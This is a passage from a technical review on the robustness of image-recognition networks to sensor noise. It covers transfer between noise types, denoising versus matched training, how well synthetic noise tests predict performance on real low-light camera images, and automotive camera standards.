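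But frequency content does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy in the strongest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the normally trained network. The training may have failed because random noise does not imitate the consistent way fog brightens and flattens a whole scene. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) later found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and architecture, so the pattern measured on one network may not hold for another.

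Making fine texture less useful during training can improve robustness without training on noisy images. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, blended half their street photographs with flat, randomly coloured versions in which each class had a single colour, so the network had to rely more on shape. Across their experiments, this raised the mIoU by up to 25 points, with especially large gains under noise. But they chose the blending strength by testing on Gaussian noise, so the result for that noise is not fully independent.

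### The distance to the decision boundary

A decision boundary separates the images a network assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is the set of images $x$ whose score $w \cdot x + b$ is zero. An image with score $s$ lies a distance $r = |s|/\|w\|$ from the boundary, where $\|w\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights.

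By the filter formula, Gaussian noise changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. The probability that it pushes a correctly classified image across the boundary is therefore

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian below $z$. If the boundary is one standard deviation away, 16% of noisy versions are errors. At 2.3 standard deviations, 1% are.

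Random noise must be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to cause an error, because little of it points towards the decision boundary. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of an image's $d$ values has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but its component towards the boundary is only about $\sigma$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ratio between the two, $\sqrt{d}$, is about 388. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this $\sqrt{d}$ relation from linear classifiers to more general ones.

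The same calculation works in reverse. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of an image when $\sigma$ is 20 DN, the boundary is 47 DN from the clean image. Spread over all the values, that distance is a change of about 0.12 DN in each, which is too small to see. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors under random noise and nearby adversarial errors are linked in this way in neural networks too. It also reports that networks trained on noise still misclassified some noisy versions of most test images, so the errors did not come from a few unusually difficult images.

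The geometry also implies that uniform and Gaussian noise of equal strength should do about the same harm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives matching scaling laws for the two. Rusak and colleagues compared them directly on ResNet-50, which most published noise tests do not do. For each ImageNet image, they increased the noise until the network gave a wrong answer. The median length of the noise vector at that point was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise, with pixel values scaled so that white is 1. Both correspond to a root mean square error of about 26 DN.

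Other kinds of noise can be much more harmful than Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate noise that would mislead ResNet-50. The noise was independent between pixels, but the second network could adjust its distribution and correlate the three colour values within each pixel. The median length of noise needed to mislead ResNet-50 was only 16.2, or about 11 DN. Good results under Gaussian noise therefore don't guarantee good results under other noise of the same strength.

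Training against noise also helps somewhat against small attacks, as the boundary explanation suggests. In one test by Rusak and colleagues, training with Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 41% to 49%. But a ResNet-50 trained against attacks did worse on images with Gaussian noise than the standard version, classifying 20.5% correctly compared with 29.3%. Part of that drop reflects its lower accuracy on clean images.

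### Does training on one noise help with another?

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known negative result in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained separate networks on different image distortions and tested each network on all of them. Each network outperformed human observers on the distortion it was trained on, wherever human data existed. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look similar to people.

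Two more networks were trained on eight kinds of image, with either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise left out. Their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11 to 14%. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeds 70%.

Two years later, Rusak and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result by training ResNet-50 on either speckle or Gaussian noise. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severity levels. The last column gives results for training with Gaussian noise at the benchmark's five strengths.

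| Test corruption | Standard training | Speckle | Gaussian, 0.5 of full scale | Gaussian, five strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 55 | 58 | 67 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 58 | 59 | 65 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 49 | 57 | 64 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 | 43 |
| Fog | 46 | 46 | 44 | 45 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 39 | 41 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 58 | 62 | 60 |
| Average of all 15 | 39 | 46 | 49 | 49 |
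| Average without noise | 42 | 45 | 47 | 45 |

Speckle noise is not among the 15 test corruptions, so its column is the clearest evidence of transfer. Training on speckle noise roughly doubled accuracy under all three test noises. Training on Gaussian noise also helped with impulse noise, where accuracy was almost as high as under Gaussian noise. The gains outside the noise group were smaller, and accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions hardly changed.

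The two studies differed in several ways:

| | Geirhos and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Network already trained on clean ImageNet |
| Classes | 16 | 1,000 |
| Noisy images | Greyscale, contrast reduced to 30% | Colour, full contrast |
| Training noise | Uniform, up to ±0.9 of full scale, or up to 95% of pixels black or white | Gaussian, usually 0.5 of full scale, or speckle |
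| Noise-free images | About one in eight in single-noise training | Half of each batch in Gaussian training |

Rusak and colleagues point to the much stronger noise in the earlier study, and a comparison of noise levels supports this explanation. Reducing the contrast to 30% makes the same noise 3.3 times as strong relative to the picture, so uniform noise of ±0.2 corresponds to about 98 DN in a full-contrast image. This is slightly more than ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise. Four of the seven non-zero levels used by Geirhos and colleagues were at least this strong.

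Networks may also need opposite strategies for different types of very strong noise, and a strategy that works for one type could fail completely for another. In a low-contrast grey image with salt-and-pepper noise, every black or white pixel is obviously wrong and every grey one is exactly right, so a network can ignore the black and white pixels and rely on the grey ones. With uniform noise, no pixel is exactly right, so the network has to average many of them.

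Greyscale and low contrast cannot explain the failure on their own, because the tests of both noise types used them. A shortage of clean images is also an unlikely explanation, since the two networks trained on many kinds of image failed as well. The starting point may have contributed, as Rusak and colleagues got worse results from training with random initial weights than from fine-tuning an existing network. Noise strength is the most likely explanation, but it is unproven because neither study repeated the other's setup with only the strength changed.

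When noise training barely improves a network, the cause may be a poor training procedure. Two studies got very different results with the same architecture, InceptionV3. Ford and colleagues trained it from random weights and added noise to every image, at a random strength between 0 and 0.4 of full scale. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an existing InceptionV3 with noise at a fixed strength of 0.4 and left half of the images clean. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 60.8%.

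### Recent results

Both transfer studies used convolutional networks that were standard at the time. More recent evidence confirms that a small amount of training noise can be enough, but adds little about transfer. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of noisy images and repeated each experiment ten times.

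A network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of the test images correctly when salt-and-pepper noise affected 20% of the pixels. When 10 to 20% of the training images contained the same noise, accuracy rose to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91 to 92%. Under Gaussian noise, training with even 5% noisy images greatly improved accuracy, although it remained lower at the strongest setting, 0.5 of full scale.

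A recovery of this size is plausible, since the damage from salt-and-pepper noise is easy to repair. But Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on the type and strength of noise it had trained on, so their results do not show whether it would withstand other types or strengths. CIFAR-10 images are also just 32 by 32 pixels, so a share of 10% may not be enough for a detector that has to find small objects in large images.

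Changing a network's architecture may help it handle noise it was not trained on. Cohen and Gilmore added a fixed rule to each layer that adjusts a unit's output according to the average input of its eight neighbours. Their networks became more accurate under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise without training on any of them, but somewhat less accurate on clean images. The experiments used small networks and datasets and did not compare the rule with other robustness methods, so it is not yet clear whether the rule works better than training on noise.

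### Matched training or denoising first

An engineer who has measured a camera's noise can train the recognition network on that noise or remove it before recognition. Yin and colleagues tested a simple form of removal by putting a low-pass filter in front of a CIFAR-10 network and training the two together. The filter kept 15 of the 32 frequencies in each direction, or 22% of the total, which reduced the standard deviation of independent noise to about 47% of its original value. Accuracy improved under noise and blur but fell under fog and reduced contrast, the same trade-off that noise training produces.

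Learned denoisers preserve edges better than such a filter. They are also useful when retraining the recognition network is impractical or when several networks share one camera. In Wei and colleagues' tests, an unchanged YOLOv5 produced more detections in dark photographs after denoising. However, denoising takes extra computing time and can remove small objects or add false detail. It also leaves smooth areas and blotches that may not have appeared in the recognition network's training images.

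Matched training, which uses images with the same kind of noise expected in use, avoids a separate denoising step and lets the network keep whatever detail helps with its task. A denoiser can add general knowledge from its own training, but it cannot recover information about the scene that the noisy image has lost. With enough data and a large enough network, matched training should therefore do at least as well as denoising first. In practice labelled data is limited, and a denoiser can learn from many unlabelled photographs, so denoising first may still help.

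The RAW-Bench results suggest that matched training may not need a perfect noise model, although the benchmark's sensor noise did not include stripes or fixed patterns.

To choose between the two approaches, an engineer should compare three systems on the same real noisy images: the original network behind a denoiser, the network fine-tuned on noisy images, and the network fine-tuned on denoised images. If the first does poorly, the third shows whether the denoised images lack information the network needs or only differ from the images it was trained on. The engineer should also test all three on clean images, because a system that works well at night may lose accuracy in daylight.

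### Scores on noise used in training

A network that scores well on a noise type used in training may have learned to tolerate noise in general, or it may have learned the statistics of that particular noise. Either would produce a high score, so the score does little to show which happened.

Rusak and colleagues' results show how similar averages can hide differences between corruptions. Training with Gaussian noise at the benchmark's own five strengths gave 67% accuracy under Gaussian noise, nine points more than training at a single strength. On the 12 corruptions other than noise, the network trained at five strengths scored lower, at 45.2% against 47.1%. The averages over all 15 corruptions were almost equal, at 49.2% for five strengths and 49.4% for one. For the network trained at five strengths, more than three quarters of the gain in that average came from the three noise corruptions.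 Rusak and colleagues sensibly put scores in brackets when the training had included a test corruption.

An engineer who trains a network on noise should keep at least one type of noise out of training and all tuning, and that type should differ from the training noise in a way that matters to the network. Uniform noise is a weak test after training on Gaussian noise, because networks respond to the two almost identically at equal strength. Blotches, stripes and isolated bright pixels are more demanding tests because they change the spatial frequencies or the distribution of the errors.

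## Whether noise tests predict performance with real cameras

An engineer might use a noise test to conclude which of two networks will do better with a real camera, how much accuracy a network will lose with that camera, or whether a system is fit for use. Each conclusion needs different evidence. If every network lost twice as much accuracy under artificial noise as on a dark road, the test would rank the losses correctly but overstate them by a factor of two. Even an accurate prediction of the loss would not show that a system is fit for use, because fitness also depends on how often the system encounters dark roads and what happens when it misses a pedestrian.

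Most published comparisons concern ranking, and they reach different conclusions.

### Real snow, fog and night

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares segmentation networks trained on the Cityscapes street images. It reports each network's mIoU on Cityscapes validation images with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions applied at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

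The table gives the correlations across networks. The last column converts each correlation $r$ into the share of network pairs that both tests would rank in the same order, which would be 50% by guessing. The formula, $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin r$, assumes that the scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
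|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions can reliably replace real ones when comparing networks, though not for every type of corruption. An agreement of 77% is useful for making a shortlist, but it would still mean choosing the worse of two networks almost a quarter of the time.

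The night result is weak evidence about sensor noise. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures brighter, so it imitates neither the darkness nor the noise of a night photograph. None of the four individual pairs involves a noise corruption, and only three of the 15 corruptions in the average are noise. ACDC's night photographs contain sensor noise, but they also contain headlights, deep shadows and coloured lamps.

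One result gives slight, indirect support to noise tests. A network's score under its worst corruption correlated slightly better with its performance on ACDC than its average score did. The worst corruption may often have been a type of noise, since noise greatly reduced the performance of the networks Kamann and Rother tested on the same dataset.

### The influence of clean accuracy

Networks that do well on clean images tend to do well on other images too, so noise and night scores can correlate even if the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. Suppose that clean scores vary between networks with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that noise and night each add independent variation with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The correlation between the noise and night scores is then 64/(64 + 20.25), or 0.76, entirely because both include the clean score. Agnihotri and colleagues' correlation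 of 0.759 is between raw scores, so it could partly reflect clean accuracy.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed this influence. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard network's accuracy on a changed test set from its accuracy on the original one. A network's effective robustness is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy:

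$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{changed}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}).$$

If the curve predicts 66% and the network reaches 68%, its effective robustness is 2 points. Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness on image corruptions and on ImageNetV2, a remake of the ImageNet test set with newly collected photographs. Among networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on the two was only 0.24.

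This is good evidence that a high corruption score does not guarantee robustness in general. It is weaker evidence against noise tests, because ImageNetV2 does not specifically test poor light or noisy sensors. Its photographs differ from those in the original ImageNet mainly in how people collected and selected them, and there is little reason to expect noise tolerance to help with that difference.

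Measurement error may also have weakened the correlation, because the differences in robustness were small. Even the most robust of the accurate networks were only about 1 to 2 points above the curve on the new datasets, and the sampling error of a score on ImageNetV2's 10,000 images is about half a point.

Taori and colleagues point out that an average over many corruptions can hide one that predicts well. They looked for such a corruption but found none that worked consistently across their natural test sets. They also did not want their results used to argue for ending research on corruptions. For noise tests, the practical lesson is to compare networks with similar clean accuracy or to calculate effective robustness.

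### Photographs under controlled camera settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. They used automatic exposure and many manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

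They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways. The scores in the table are percent accuracy. "Digital changes" means artificial changes to the training images, including the augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment. "Real photographs" means half of the training images came from the ImageNet-ES validation set.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
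| With digital changes | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| With real photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| With both | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training on digitally altered images raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not help on ImageNet-ES. An engineer who chose between the first two networks by their ImageNet-C scores would have gained nothing with this camera. Training on real photographs had nearly the opposite effect, although some of the benefit may come from using the same screen, room and camera for training and testing.

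The fine-tuning started from only 1,000 original pictures, so the result may not hold for full-scale training. In another test by Baek and colleagues, a published ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% over all manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the standard version. They list a larger pretraining dataset for the more robust network, so the augmentation may not account for the whole gain.

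ImageNet-ES also tests robustness to exposure more than robustness to noise. In the test set, shutter speed varies by a factor of 250 and aperture changes the light by a factor of about 10, so the light reaching the sensor varies by a factor of about 2,560. ISO varies by a further factor of 64. Many of the pictures are therefore nearly black or nearly white, and a network can fail on them however well it tolerates noise. The standard ResNet-50 scored 80.1% at the best manual settings and 32.2% with automatic exposure. One possible reason for the lower score is that a camera in a dark room tends to overexpose a bright screen.

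A photographed screen differs from a real object because it emits its own light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the dataset uses printed pictures and six lighting conditions instead of two.

The studies disagree largely because they measured different things. The ACDC comparison used raw scores in bad weather and at night, Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy and mostly used new photographs, and ImageNet-ES changed the exposure. None of them isolated sensor noise. A more direct study would measure one camera's noise at night-time light levels and add it to daytime pictures from that camera. It would then check whether networks with similar clean scores rank in the same order on these pictures as on real night pictures from the same streets.

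### What changes in low light

A standard noise test keeps everything except the noise constant. In real low light, several other things change too:

- **Blur.** The camera exposes for longer to collect more light, so moving objects smear.
- **Colour.** Warm street lamps emit little blue light, so white balance amplifies the blue channel and its noise.
- **Contrast.** Headlights can saturate the sensor while a pedestrian beside them is almost black.
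- **Processing.** Many cameras denoise more strongly at high gain, which removes fine detail together with the noise.

In low light, a camera can reduce noise by exposing for longer, but this increases motion blur. If shot noise dominates and the light falls to a quarter, exposing four times as long keeps the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) the same but makes the blur four times as wide. Keeping the same exposure time leaves the blur unchanged but halves the SNR. A test that adds noise to sharp pictures covers only the case where the exposure time stays the same.

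*Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* (Lin, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) calculates the motion blur from a car crossing the view at 50 km/h, 100 metres away. With a camera that has 41 pixels per degree, the car moves almost 10 pixels during a 30-millisecond exposure.

They then modeled a stop sign at 50 lux, with shot noise, dark noise and blur, and ran the detector YOLOv5m and a text reader on the simulated images. The table gives the longest exposure, in milliseconds, at which each performed well. The moving sign crossed the image at 200 pixels per second.

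| Sign size (pixels) | Detection, still | Detection, moving | Reading, still | Reading, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 75 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| 50 × 50 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 32 |
| 100 × 100 | 84 | 78 | 80 | 43 |

When the sign was still, overexposure set the limit. Motion lowered the detection limit most for the smallest sign, because a blur of a few pixels covers a larger share of it. Motion roughly halved the reading limit at every sign size.

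Exposures can also be too short. The detector needed an exposure of at least 5 milliseconds to find the smallest sign, so at 50 lux the usable range for the moving sign was roughly 5 to 20 milliseconds. At 5 lux, a tenth of the light, the camera would need about 50 milliseconds to collect the same number of photons. If blur still limits the exposure to about 20 milliseconds, no exposure time works. The detector could therefore pass a noise test on sharp signs and a blur test on bright ones but still miss the moving sign on a dim road.

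SNR was a poor guide to detection in this experiment. The SNR of a uniform patch hardly changes when the picture blurs. SNR measured at an edge rose suddenly at an exposure of 20 milliseconds because the pixels were saturating, although the picture did not improve. Two measures that combine noise with sharpness, Shannon information capacity and noise-equivalent quanta, predicted the effect of exposure time better. All the measures predicted detection poorly when only the blur varied.

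Lin and colleagues tested the detector on simulated greyscale pictures of one sign and recorded its confidence rather than its accuracy on a varied test set. The exact limits they found therefore do not apply to a real camera, although the trade-off still does.

### Detection in real raw images

In *RAWild*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on raw images from several cameras. Their results allow a rough comparison between simulated and real low light. PASCALRAW-Low contains artificially darkened photographs, and LOD contains real low-light photographs from a Canon camera. ROD and AODRAW contain real raw images taken in varied conditions. The table gives mAP in percent for a RetinaNet detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, counting a detection as correct only if it overlaps the true box by at least half. ReconfigISP, like RAW-Adapter, is a processing stage trained together with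 the detector.

| Processing before the detector | PASCALRAW-Low | LOD | ROD | AODRAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear raw) | 76.7 | 57.1 | 30.4 | 23.0 |
| Conventional ISP | 83.9 | 58.8 | 41.8 | 32.4 |
| ReconfigISP | 85.6 | 53.8 | 34.4 | 29.0 |
| RAW-Adapter | 86.5 | 60.8 | 39.5 | 29.3 |

In simulated darkness, both trained stages, ReconfigISP and RAW-Adapter, did better than the conventional ISP. On the real photographs, ReconfigISP did worse than the conventional ISP on all three datasets, and RAW-Adapter did better only on LOD. With a stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, the order on LOD changed again, and unprocessed raw images scored highest of the four at 37.1, although they were clearly the worst on PASCALRAW-Low at either threshold.

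An engineer who chose the processing based on the simulated results could therefore have chosen poorly for another camera. But the datasets also differ in scenes, object classes and sensors, so the simulation of darkness may not have caused the change in order. For the same reason, scores in different columns are not comparable.

Liu and colleagues also tested detectors trained on LOD, ROD and AODRAW on images with altered exposure, colour temperature or bit depth. The mAP fell sharply once any of the three moved away from the training conditions. A noise test that keeps exposure and colour temperature fixed would miss the detectors' sensitivity to both.

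### Simple tests and physical tests

Simple noise tests are quick and repeatable. A program can add noise to thousands of labelled pictures, and another laboratory can reproduce exactly the same images. Photographing images with a real camera takes much longer. For ImageNet-ES, the pauses between camera settings, lighting changes and pictures alone add up to about two and a half days. Noise tests can also reveal weaknesses early. If a detector's accuracy drops sharply at a certain noise level, or two networks with equal clean scores differ greatly under noise, an engineer can investigate before the camera exists.

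Critics can reply that a weakness matters only if a camera can trigger it. Training against noise that cameras never produce may reduce accuracy on clean images without any benefit, and passing a test without stripes, blotches or blur is weak evidence that a network will work for night driving. This objection is convincing against tests with fixed severity levels. It is weaker when the noise strengths come from calibrating the camera, though even those tests usually leave out motion blur.

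Tests with a real sensor do not depend on a sensor model being right, and they include effects that nobody thought to simulate, such as the iPhone's hidden smoothing of raw images. Ulreich, Funk Drechsler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validating Camera Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Vision Systems* that the use of deep learning requires more effort to validate simulated cameras.

A physical test covers only a few conditions, and its result applies to the equipment used. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* describes proving-ground tests for the 2026 crash-avoidance protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. The tests used one camera and one long-range radar. Outdoors, light and weather change between runs, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. Laboratories can control the conditions, but they often test the camera without the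 network. For example, DXOMARK's *Automotive Image Sensor Evaluation Report* (2024), a sample report from a commercial laboratory, evaluates the raw sensor and lens.

An engineer can simulate every condition of interest and check the results by photographing real scenes in two or three of those conditions, including the darkest. If the performance loss on real photographs differs from the simulated loss by more than the sampling error, the simulation lacks something that affects the network. If the two losses agree, the simulated results for conditions between those tested become more credible.

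### Automotive standards and guidance

The main standard for measuring car cameras is IEEE 2020-2024, which appeared in March 2025. According to the working group's *P2020* page (IEEE Standards Association), the industry had no consistent way to measure automotive image quality, and existing methods did not necessarily suit computer vision. IEEE (2024) describes the standard as a set of objective test methods, and noise is one of the image quality factors it covers.

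During its development, the noise part mostly followed existing camera standards but adapted their procedures to fisheye lenses, high-dynamic-range images, near-infrared light and a wide range of temperatures. It separated random noise from fixed patterns, as a matched noise model must. These measurements can supply the parameters for a noise test, but because they describe the camera, low measured noise does not show that a particular detector works with it.

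ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera may meet its specification but be too noisy at night for the detector that uses its images. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A noise test can contribute evidence to a safety argument under either document, but the argument has to cover the function in the vehicle's actual operating conditions, which a benchmark score does not.

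The British research project Sim4CAMSens, which ran from 2023 to 2025, studied how to test and simulate cameras, lidar and radar. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) reviews existing standards and test methods, analyses data from winter test campaigns and describes new laboratory methods. As a research report, it does not set requirements for manufacturers. It uses "noise factor" in the broad sense common among vehicle engineers, so a camera can handle many of these factors well without having low read noise.

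According to TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026), one of the project's partners also developed a method for deriving the minimum accuracy of a simulation from the engineering requirements. For sensor noise, the minimum could be that the simulated standard deviation is within 10% of the camera's at every brightness, and that the simulated loss in mAP is within 2 points of the loss on real night images.
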